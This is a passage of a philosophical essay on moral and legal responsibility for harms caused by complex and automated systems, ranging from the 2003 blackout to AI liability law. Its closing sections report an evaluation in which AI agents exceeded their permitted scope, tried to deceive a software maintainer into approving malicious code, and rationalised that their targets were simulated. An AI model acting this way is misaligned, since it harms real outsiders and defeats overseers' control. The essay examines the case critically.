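The official reports amply support the first step, and few people would deny the second. The fourth step is doubtful, and Bennett hardly argues for it. Suppose a lifeguard falls asleep on duty and a swimmer drowns. The swimmer would not have drowned without the cold water, the current and a cramp, none of which the lifeguard caused. We still blame the lifeguard, who had a duty to watch and could have saved the swimmer by doing so.

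Step 4 looks stronger than it is because "fully responsible" can mean two things. It can mean being the only one responsible, and Bennett is right that nobody was solely responsible for the blackout. It can also mean having no excuse. If two people push a car into a river, neither may have been able to move it alone, but that doesn't excuse either of them. Bennett needs to show that depending on others is an excuse, and facts about electricity or trees don't show that.

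She could answer that she rejects only the complete autonomy to which Kant aspired, and that harsh punishment presupposes it. Many philosophers would agree with her about punishment, but their reasons concern free will. Those reasons apply equally to someone who commits a murder alone with his bare hands, so the blackout adds little to them. They would also apply to the torturers who outrage her. She can say that outrage is useful even when nobody is fully responsible, but the same may be true of blaming an energy company.

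Bennett's conclusion is more plausible for the individual employees. Several people each knew part of what was going wrong. FirstEnergy's technicians knew that the servers had failed. The neighbouring utility knew about one of the lines. The regional coordinator's computers received signals from the switches on the failed lines, but its software didn't connect those signals to the lines. The operators, who had the authority to cut demand, knew very little of this. Perhaps they should have wondered why no alarms arrived for so long, when NERC would have expected scores of routine ones, but it would be harsh to blame any of them for the whole blackout. If the organisations couldn't be held responsible either, there might be a responsibility gap. But the organisations could have made sure the information reached the people who needed it, and most of NERC's nine causes are failures to do so.

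Bennett's premises do support a wider search for causes, and the relays show why that matters. Each relay protected a line or a generator as its engineers had set it to, but together the relays spread the blackout. The Task Force found that nobody had coordinated the relays' settings to limit a cascade. An investigator who wanted only to find a guilty operator would have missed this. Because relays also ended the cascade by cutting off the affected region, people could not simply remove them and had to decide how they should work together.

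### Whether the market was to blame

In *Problems with Bennett's Vibrant Matter*, the media scholar Sean Cubitt (2010) accuses Bennett of leaving out the deregulated energy market. He compares Ohio with California, which by his account had one serious rolling blackout before deregulation and 38 between December 2000 and June 2001, when the state regulated its market again. He thinks the aims of making a profit and supplying power conflicted in both places.

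A reader correctly pointed out in a comment on the post that Bennett does discuss deregulation, long-distance trading and the lack of any incentive to produce reactive power. Cubitt did not defend his original claim and instead suggested that Bennett still separates the economic system from the technical one. He proposed that the grid consists of the incompatible demands people make on it, including that it keep working whatever happens.

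Cubitt's evidence about profit in Ohio is weak. He admits that it is hard to show that FirstEnergy moved power in and out of the region as the energy trader Enron had done in California. He takes the untrimmed trees as a sign that FirstEnergy cared only about its share price, but its tree care was no worse than average. The whole industry may have been saving money on trees, but he would need spending figures to show that.

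Cubitt's revised objection identifies a weakness in lists like Bennett's. Listing profit motives alongside coal and wire doesn't show which shaped the others. If plants are paid for ordinary power but not for reactive power, that explains why they produce too little reactive power, and changing the payments might solve the problem, whereas the wire doesn't explain why plants are paid this way. An account of an assemblage is more useful when it traces such dependencies, which often lead back to rules that people made and can change.

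### Unequal parts in a shared action

In *Accidental Agents*, Martin Crowley (2022) wants to keep distributed agency without treating all the participants as equivalent. He rejects the view that only humans act because only they have a conscious and sovereign will. He also rejects any version of distributed agency that leaves no room for decisive action, because his subject is politics, where he thinks people need to be able to take sides and fight.

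Crowley defends Bennett against critics such as Andreas Malm, who argues that she confuses agency with causation. A meteorite makes a difference, Malm says, but it doesn't act. Crowley replies that Bennett never abandons the distinction between people and other things, and that her aim is to help people act more wisely. This is a fair reading, since Bennett grants that humans can form intentions and reflect on what they do. But it doesn't answer Malm's complaint about the word "agency", because Bennett could urge people to pay more attention to trees and relays while still calling those things only causes.

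Crowley replaces "assemblage" with two terms to avoid treating everything as equivalent. An *array* is everything present in a situation, and an *alliance* is the part of it that turns out to have acted together and made a decisive difference. Another Ohio line, Stuart–Atlanta, shows how this distinction can be useful. The line failed at 14:02 after touching a tree, but the Task Force's simulations showed that its loss didn't bring down the lines near Cleveland. On that evidence, the failure belonged only to the array. However, the regional coordinator's monitoring software had no record that the line was out, so it couldn't produce usable results when FirstEnergy needed help. The missing record therefore belonged to the alliance.

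This sorts causes better than a single list does, but the trees and the alarm software still belong to the alliance, so it doesn't yet tell us who should answer for the blackout. Crowley wants to keep the idea of responsibility and speaks of mapping where accountability lies within an alliance. But he refuses to say in advance which kinds of beings have which capacities. He thinks participants get their capacities from their positions in the alliance, which emerges only through the action.

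FirstEnergy's position explains much of its responsibility. It owned the lines and had the right to cut the trees, and any other company in that position would have had the same duty. But a relay in that position would have had no duty, because a requirement can bind only something that can understand it, as a company can through its staff. FirstEnergy had both that ability and the duty years before the trees reached the lines.

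## Who is responsible for what an automated system does

A relay can't have a duty because it can't understand a requirement. A language model can at least read a rule, explain it and identify what would break it. This raises the question of whether such a system could itself answer for a harm and, if it can't, whether some person or organisation always can. Much of the disagreement comes from mixing up the several meanings of "responsible".

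### Four kinds of responsibility

Suppose a dog gets out through an open gate and bites a postman. The case involves several kinds of responsibility:

- *Causal responsibility.* The dog caused the bite, and whoever left the gate open helped to cause it.
- *Blame.* The owner deserves blame if she knew the dog was dangerous and left the gate open anyway. She deserves none if a thief broke the lock.
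- *Answerability.* The postman can fairly ask the owner what happened, and she owes him an explanation even if she did nothing wrong.
- *Legal liability.* In California, a dog's owner generally has to pay for a bite even if she took care and the dog had never bitten anyone.

The owner can therefore be liable without being to blame, and the dog has no duty to explain the bite even though it caused it. Similarly, nobody may be to blame for what a machine did, even when a company has to pay for the damage.

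### When blame is fair

Philosophers usually set three conditions for blaming someone fairly. The person needs *control* over what happened, which a driver lacks during a first epileptic seizure. She needs *knowledge* of the relevant facts, which a nurse lacks if a factory has mislabelled a drug. She also needs the *ability to respond to reasons*, which is why we don't blame a two-year-old who lets the dog out. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who worked out this last condition in detail, say a person must be able both to recognise reasons for acting differently, including moral ones, and to act on them.

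A person who lacked control or knowledge when harm occurred can still be to blame because of an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but he could have decided not to drink before driving. Philosophers call this *tracing*, because they trace the blame back to a moment when the person did have control and knowledge. Tracing is especially important for machines, since people make most of their decisions about a machine long before it causes harm.

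### Matthias's responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines would increasingly cause harms for which nobody had the control and knowledge that responsibility requires. With an ordinary product, the maker passes control to the user through the instructions. If you burn your house down while using a candle properly, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. A learning machine can do things that neither the instructions nor the design specified. In one of his examples, a lift system that keeps adjusting to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money.

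His argument has five premises:

1. It is fair to blame someone for what a machine does only if she had enough knowledge and control.
2. The maker of a learning machine can't predict in detail what it will do, because it goes on changing after it leaves the factory.
3. A machine that learns on the job has to make mistakes, because it learns by trying things out.
4. People often can't supervise it, because it works too fast, has more information than they do, or works where no expert is available.
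5. We can't do without such machines.

He concludes that a responsibility gap is opening and that we have to address it in both morality and law.

Most philosophers accept the first premise, but tracing responsibility back to earlier decisions limits what the premise excuses. The maker didn't control whether the lift neglected the 34th floor, but did decide to sell a lift that experiments while carrying passengers. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a maker who didn't properly advertise the dangers might be responsible for selling such lifts. He treats this as a separate point, but it may be the main one for the executive.

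The second premise is true of the details of an error but much less true of the kind of error. The maker can't foresee which floor the lift will neglect, but can foresee that it will sometimes neglect one. Matthias answers that statistics on how well lifts perform can't guarantee that a particular lift won't fail. But blame rarely depends on a guarantee. To be blamed, someone who throws bricks off a roof doesn't need to know whom they will hit, and FirstEnergy didn't need to know which tree would touch which line.

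Even if the third premise is true, designers can choose where a machine makes its mistakes and limit how bad they get. The stormwater program for Norfolk made its early mistakes in a simulation, so they flooded no real streets. A lift control program could freely try different ways of sending cars, as long as a fixed rule sent one to anyone who had waited five minutes.

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, responds to the fourth premise. He accepts that self-driving cars and military robots have a fairly sophisticated kind of agency, but denies that they act independently of people. Humans start, supervise and manage them, so he thinks we should see the humans and machines as collaborating. As *Instrumental Robots* explains, he calls this supervised agency, in which a system pursues a goal under rules while some authority can stop it or take over. The people in charge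 then bear responsibility much as the senior partner in a joint project does.

*Instrumental Robots* accepts that machines have supervised agency but rejects collaboration, and suggests instead that people use such agents as instruments. Under either description, responsibility leads back to a human. de Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, raises a harder problem. Several people may be involved with a car without obviously collaborating. A programmer, a fleet manager and a passenger may never have heard of each other, and it can be unclear which of them was supervising. Nyholm's answer works best where an organisation has decided in advance who supervises.

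The fifth premise presents an all-or-nothing choice, but we can use learning machines for some jobs and not others, or limit what they may do. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare learning machines with bridges, which occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable care. We accept such accidents if the risk to each person is as low as technology allows. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) agree that some gaps in blame are acceptable. They object that engineers know what reasonable care involves for a bridge, whereas people still disagree about what it involves for AI.

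Blameless accidents predate learning machines. Matthias himself gives the example of a remote-controlled vehicle on Mars that falls into a hole during a sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss. Matthias therefore needs to show that learning machines will make such accidents much more common or much worse. He shows this only where people release machines without knowing their typical errors or without agreeing on who should watch them, and someone could have avoided those failures.

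Friedman's *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* sorts philosophers into those who doubt that there are gaps, those who accept them without much concern and those who are worried. Daniel Tigard, one of the doubters, argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that holding someone responsible is a flexible practice, which people can extend to new kinds of technology. This is plausible for answerability, since we can check a system's records and correct it, but less so for blame, because correcting a lift doesn't give the executive anyone to resent. Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, thinks that we should sometimes welcome a gap. When every option is terrible, as when a hospital has too few ventilators, letting a machine decide could spare a doctor the guilt. But somebody still has to choose the machine's rule, so the guilt may only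 move to that earlier decision.

Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, trace much of the dispute to an older one about how responsibility relates to resentment and similar attitudes. People who think blame mainly expresses resentment will find a responsibility gap wherever resentment has no proper target, while those who think blame mainly serves to prevent harm will care more about who can fix the system.

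### Gaps in explanation and in duty

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think there are four responsibility gaps, and that Matthias noticed only the *culpability gap*, in which nobody can fairly be blamed. In a *moral accountability gap*, people can't explain their own decisions to each other, as when a doctor relies on a diagnostic program whose workings even its designers don't understand. In a *public accountability gap*, citizens can't get an explanation from their government. For example, some American states used private contractors' software to allocate welfare benefits, and the contractors couldn't or wouldn't explain its mistakes. An *active responsibility gap* concerns duties people have before anything goes wrong. For example, a manager at a technology company may sincerely believe that a product's effects on its users' privacy are not her concern.

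These gaps can occur separately. If a hospital buys a diagnostic program without testing it, we may know whom to blame for a wrong diagnosis and still be unable to explain the diagnosis. The gaps also don't require machines that learn. Large organisations have long caused harms to which many people each contributed a little. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. *Computing and Moral Responsibility* makes a similar point about systems in which people and technical components share tasks and affect one another. The more complex such a system is, the harder it is to say afterwards who was responsible.

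Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recommend designing for "meaningful human control", which has two conditions. The system, including the people and rules around it, should respond to the relevant people's reasons. At least one person involved in its design or use should also understand both what it can do and their own moral responsibility for it. These conditions don't require anyone to operate the system directly, but the second is still demanding, because a company can employ thousands of people without having one who meets it.

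### The person nearest the machine

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish studied accidents in automated systems, including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. On Flight 447, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little training in flying by hand at high altitude, then stalled the aircraft. Elish found that blame for such accidents tends to fall on the nearest human operator, who may have had only limited control. She calls that person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers.

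A crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows the same pattern. A self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Its sensors had detected her more than five seconds earlier, but the software kept changing its classification of her. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while the software was driving. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, and Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Vasquez failed at the job, but people are bad at watching a machine for hours when it rarely needs intervention.

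Elish's cases show how blame can fall on an operator, but not how often it does. They are still a warning about Nyholm's position, because calling someone a supervisor doesn't give her control. The researchers who approved COTSbot's injections one at a time had control because they could look at each animal and refuse. One person approving injections for fifty robots at once would have much less control, and it would be unfair to blame her for every mistake.

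### Accountable but not to blame

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed in 2004 that a machine could be a moral agent without deserving blame. On their account, an agent interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without an outside stimulus, and can change the rules by which it does so. It is a *moral* agent if its actions can cause moral good or harm. List notes that, in their view, a moral agent needs neither free will nor mental states. A search-and-rescue dog, for example, does good when it finds a buried child, even if it is only doing what its trainer taught it.

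Floridi and Sanders separate accountability from responsibility. A machine is accountable if it is the source of a harm, and people can then repair, isolate or delete it. Responsibility, which makes praise and blame appropriate, requires more, including intentions. This distinction is useful in practice because an engineer can shut down a dangerous program without first settling whether it has a mind. But "accountable" then means little more than "the cause we should fix", and moral agency in this sense requires much less than being subject to moral requirements and open to blame for breaking them.

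Deborah Johnson objected in 2006 that computer systems are part of the moral world but aren't moral agents, because they have no intentions to act. Designers build purposes into these systems, and users add to those purposes. Similarly, a landmine has no intentions, but describing it as just a piece of metal would leave out the soldiers' aim of maiming whoever stepped there, even if it maims a farmer decades after the war.

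Johnson's view fits COTSbot well, since people chose its target, needle and poison. It fits a language model less well, because training can produce behaviour the developers didn't want. Johnson could answer that the developers wanted a system that finds its own way to a goal, and knew it would surprise them. That answer makes the developers responsible through tracing, but it doesn't show that everything the system does reflects somebody's intention.

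### What the theories of agency imply

Suppose COTSbot, working alone, injects the wrong animal. The theories of agency differ over whether it acts, but none of them makes it a fit target of blame:

| Theory | Does the robot act? | What follows for responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Standard theory | Only if its own beliefs and desires cause the injection | If it has none, any intention or carelessness was human |
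| Intentional stance | Barely, since a description of its mechanism predicts it about as well | Little, because having a goal doesn't involve grasping a moral requirement |
| Self-maintenance | No | A penalty would mean nothing to it, because nothing is at stake for it |
| Actor-network theory | Yes, together with the poison, the photographs and the crew | Investigators should look at all the contributors, but need another test to decide who had a duty |
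| Agential realism | The question is badly formed | People should answer for where their practices draw the line between starfish and everything else |
| Object-oriented ontology | Yes, but so does the needle | Almost nothing |

Even on the theories that most readily credit machines with agency, a machine can act without being to blame. List, for example, holds that a system could meet all his conditions for free will and still not be a moral agent. Spreading agency across things also doesn't necessarily excuse people, as Bennett's case of the blackout shows.

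Object-oriented ontology gives the least guidance. Harman would insist that a company is a real thing over and above its employees, which supports holding the company responsible as well as whoever operated the system. But he would also say that a robot or a shed is real over and above its parts. To explain why the company has duties and the shed has none, we have to ask what each can understand and do, and his theory doesn't answer that.

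Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel take a relational approach to ethics. They object to the usual method of first establishing whether a thing has some property, such as consciousness, and then deciding how to treat it. They argue that we can't observe such properties directly, and that in practice people give things moral standing through the way they live with them. A family may hold a funeral for a robot dog without any theory about its inner life.

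This view is mainly about what we owe to machines, but it could also bear on what machines owe us, since people might come to treat a household robot as answerable. The danger is that a manufacturer could deflect complaints by building a robot that apologises charmingly. A relation is a poor guide to responsibility if one party has designed it for profit. Coeckelbergh's work on responsibility is more useful when he asks who is owed an answer as well as who should give it. A patient, a passenger or a bereaved relative can be owed an explanation even if nobody is to blame.

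### Legal agency without moral agency

People often confuse whether a machine is a moral agent with whether it could be a legal one, and Fourie proposes to separate the two questions. Drawing on Kant, Fourie ties morality to an agent's inner motives and law to the outward form of dealings between agents. A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights or duties. Legal agency is the further ability to create, change or end rights and duties by one's own actions. A newborn baby, for example, is a legal person but can't sign a contract.

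Fourie classifies agency as moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight combinations. An adult who signs a contract is an individual, legal, human agent. A corporation is uncontroversially a collective, legal, non-human agent. An AI system with legal agency would be an individual, legal, non-human agent, which Fourie calls controversial. Fourie considers it unlikely that any AI system is a moral agent, because the threshold for moral agency is so high.

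A corporation can be a legal agent even though people disagree about whether it is a moral agent, and courts have fined companies without having to settle that question. Peter French argued that a corporation forms its own intentions through its decision-making rules. Manuel Velasquez replied that only its members act and that talk of corporate intentions is a useful fiction.

Fourie thinks legal agency for AI may become worth considering when a system behaves persistently and autonomously in ways that are hard to detect and that nobody can adequately trace to a human decision. Legal agency would add a layer of responsibility without replacing that of developers, owners and deployers. Fourie admits that the next step is harder: deciding what duties and rights the system would have and what would happen when it broke a rule.

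A fine works on a corporation because the corporation has money and employs people who want to keep it. An AI system has no money or employees unless someone provides them. If it had only a small fund, a developer could let it take the legal blame and leave victims to share that fund. It is also unclear whether the legal agent would be the model or a single session, since the same model can run in thousands of sessions at once. Deleting one session would be a very small punishment, while deleting the model would also remove sessions that had done nothing wrong.

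### Rivers and robots as legal persons

New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, under a settlement with the river's Māori tribes, who had pressed their claims since the nineteenth century. The law describes the river as a living whole from the mountains to the sea and gives it the rights, powers, duties and liabilities of a legal person. Two people act in its name. The tribes with interests in the river nominate one and the government nominates the other.

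The river's legal status gives its guardians standing to protect it. They make the decisions, and nobody had to show that the river itself has beliefs or makes decisions. Most proposals for AI personhood have a different purpose. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that would be responsible for the damage they caused. More than 150 specialists in AI, robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter against the idea, and the Commission did not adopt it.

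Legal personhood mainly allows a river to sue, which gives people a new reason to be careful. For a robot, it would mainly allow others to sue the robot, which might give its makers less reason to be careful unless they remained liable too. An insurance fund could compensate victims just as well without making the robot a person.

Some American states have ruled out personhood for both machines and parts of nature. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects. Utah passed a similar law in 2024, and its list includes AI, bodies of water, plants and the weather. These laws treat the two cases as one, but the arguments for them are quite different, so a person can support guardians for a river and still think that a company should be responsible for what its software does.

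### The law in December 2026

Existing law mostly assigns responsibility to a human or a company, but Chiappetta and Mahari warn that this may not always be possible. Some legal claims depend on a person's state of mind or on fault. If a system takes a long series of steps that nobody specified, the developer may have lacked the required intention and the user may have been too far removed from the decision. The system itself can't bear legal duties, so there may be nobody to hold liable.

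The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive avoids part of this problem by not requiring fault. A manufacturer has to compensate people if its defective product injures them or damages their private property or data, even if the manufacturer was careful. The directive treats software as a product, including AI that runs on a remote server. A court judging whether a product is defective has to consider the effects of any ability the product has to keep learning after its release. Manufacturers also remain liable for defects that come from updates they control. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

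For liability, this largely defeats the excuse in Matthias's second premise, but the injured person must still prove a defect, the damage and a link between them. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the link, and the manufacturer can then try to disprove it. Member states may still let manufacturers escape liability for defects that nobody could have discovered with the knowledge of the time.

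In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who sue for negligence. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and completed the withdrawal that October. Negligence claims therefore still depend on each country's own rules.

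California addressed the excuse more directly with AB 316, a law in force since January 2026. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend themselves by claiming that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the system didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that someone else shares the fault, so the law doesn't make them automatically liable. The rule is sensible even if some AI systems are agents, because an employer usually can't escape liability for an employee's work by arguing that the employee made her own decisions.

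### The wrong animal

If a robot like COTSbot injects a harmless sea star while working alone on the reef, the robot, the poison and the people who launched the robot are all causes of the harm. The robot controls its needle in the sense that its software guides it, but the robot can't recognise a reason to spare the animal, so it fails the third condition for blame.

The team couldn't have predicted this particular mistake, but it could have known the error rate. Where starfish are rare, even a low rate can mean dozens of wrong injections, and a team that launches the robot knowing this has accepted those mistakes. Whether the team deserves blame depends on whether the reef gains enough to justify them and whether the team could easily have avoided more of them, for example by raising the level of certainty required for an injection.

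Matthias discusses a similar choice in a program that detects lung cancer. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. He thinks they can't fairly be held responsible for a false alarm if people knew the program's limits beforehand. They may well deserve no blame, but patients can still fairly ask them to explain why they preferred one kind of error. The reef team owes a similar explanation for its aim of avoiding false positives.

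The European directive provides compensation for people, and a wild sea star has no owner who could claim for it. Australian law instead requires anyone who uses the Great Barrier Reef Marine Park to take all reasonable steps to prevent or minimise harm to its environment. The people who run the robot have this duty whether or not the robot is an agent. If Australia gave the reef legal personhood on the Whanganui model, guardians could also bring a claim in the reef's name.

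### The test of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s test of Mythos 5 is a harder case, because the system can discuss the reasons it seems to have ignored. AISI set several models a cyber-security challenge inside a simulated network. According to its *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the permitted scope in 10 of 122 runs and took 19 such actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those runs to Mythos 5, which AISI tested in 43 runs. At worst, the model tried to trick a software project's maintainer into approving malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI (2026) reported after further investigation that the incident had caused no real-world harm, so there may be little for a court to compensate. But an attempt can still deserve blame, and the model did interfere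 with the project's work.

AISI's choices made the attempt possible. It had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt made it seem that no permitted solution existed, though the model also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. Nobody was monitoring the runs live for this kind of behaviour, and nobody had specifically told the model to leave outsiders alone. AISI had accepted the risk with earlier models and admits that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

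This is a clear case for tracing. AISI didn't foresee the deception, but that excuses AISI less than it would an ordinary user, because AISI's job is to find out what dangerous things models can do. In its favour, such settings were common practice, and it stopped the runs within an hour of discovering the problem. It has also met much of its duty to answer for what happened by telling the people affected, publishing its mistakes and asking the evaluation organisation METR for an independent review.

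Whether the model could be to blame depends largely on how it responds to reasons. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They took a summary of the model's work from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation or asked it about the situation. The more of this information the model had, the more often it correctly answered that an attack would hurt a real person and was out of scope. But it kept attacking in every run they observed, even with all 16 pieces. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

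In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, the model could often recognise the moral reason but didn't act on it. It responded much better to an explicit prohibition, stopping in 22 of 25 runs. A person who behaved this way would seem to care more about orders than about victims, and we would probably blame her. The model also tended to conclude on poor evidence that its target was simulated. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such assistants too. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, which would be a bad excuse for a person who did the same.

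The comparison with a person assumes that the same agent gave the answers and carried out the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training may instead have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. The correct answers would then show what the model can say when asked, but would be weak evidence that it could have used the same knowledge while working. For every model they tested, the written reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people in fewer than six in ten of the attacking runs.

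If that explanation is right, Anthropic bears much of the responsibility for the model's disposition because it trained the model. How much blame it deserves depends on what it could have detected beforehand. Most of the models in the follow-up, including two from OpenAI, had the same problem. They often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would cause harm. This makes the flaw harder to call one company's oversight, but it also gives every developer less excuse for being surprised by it now.

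Treating the model as a legal agent would have added little here. One agent left public notes offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind, so it isn't clear which run a court would hold liable. People could take all the steps that could prevent a repetition. AISI has begun to restrict internet access and build live monitoring, and developers can change how they train their models.
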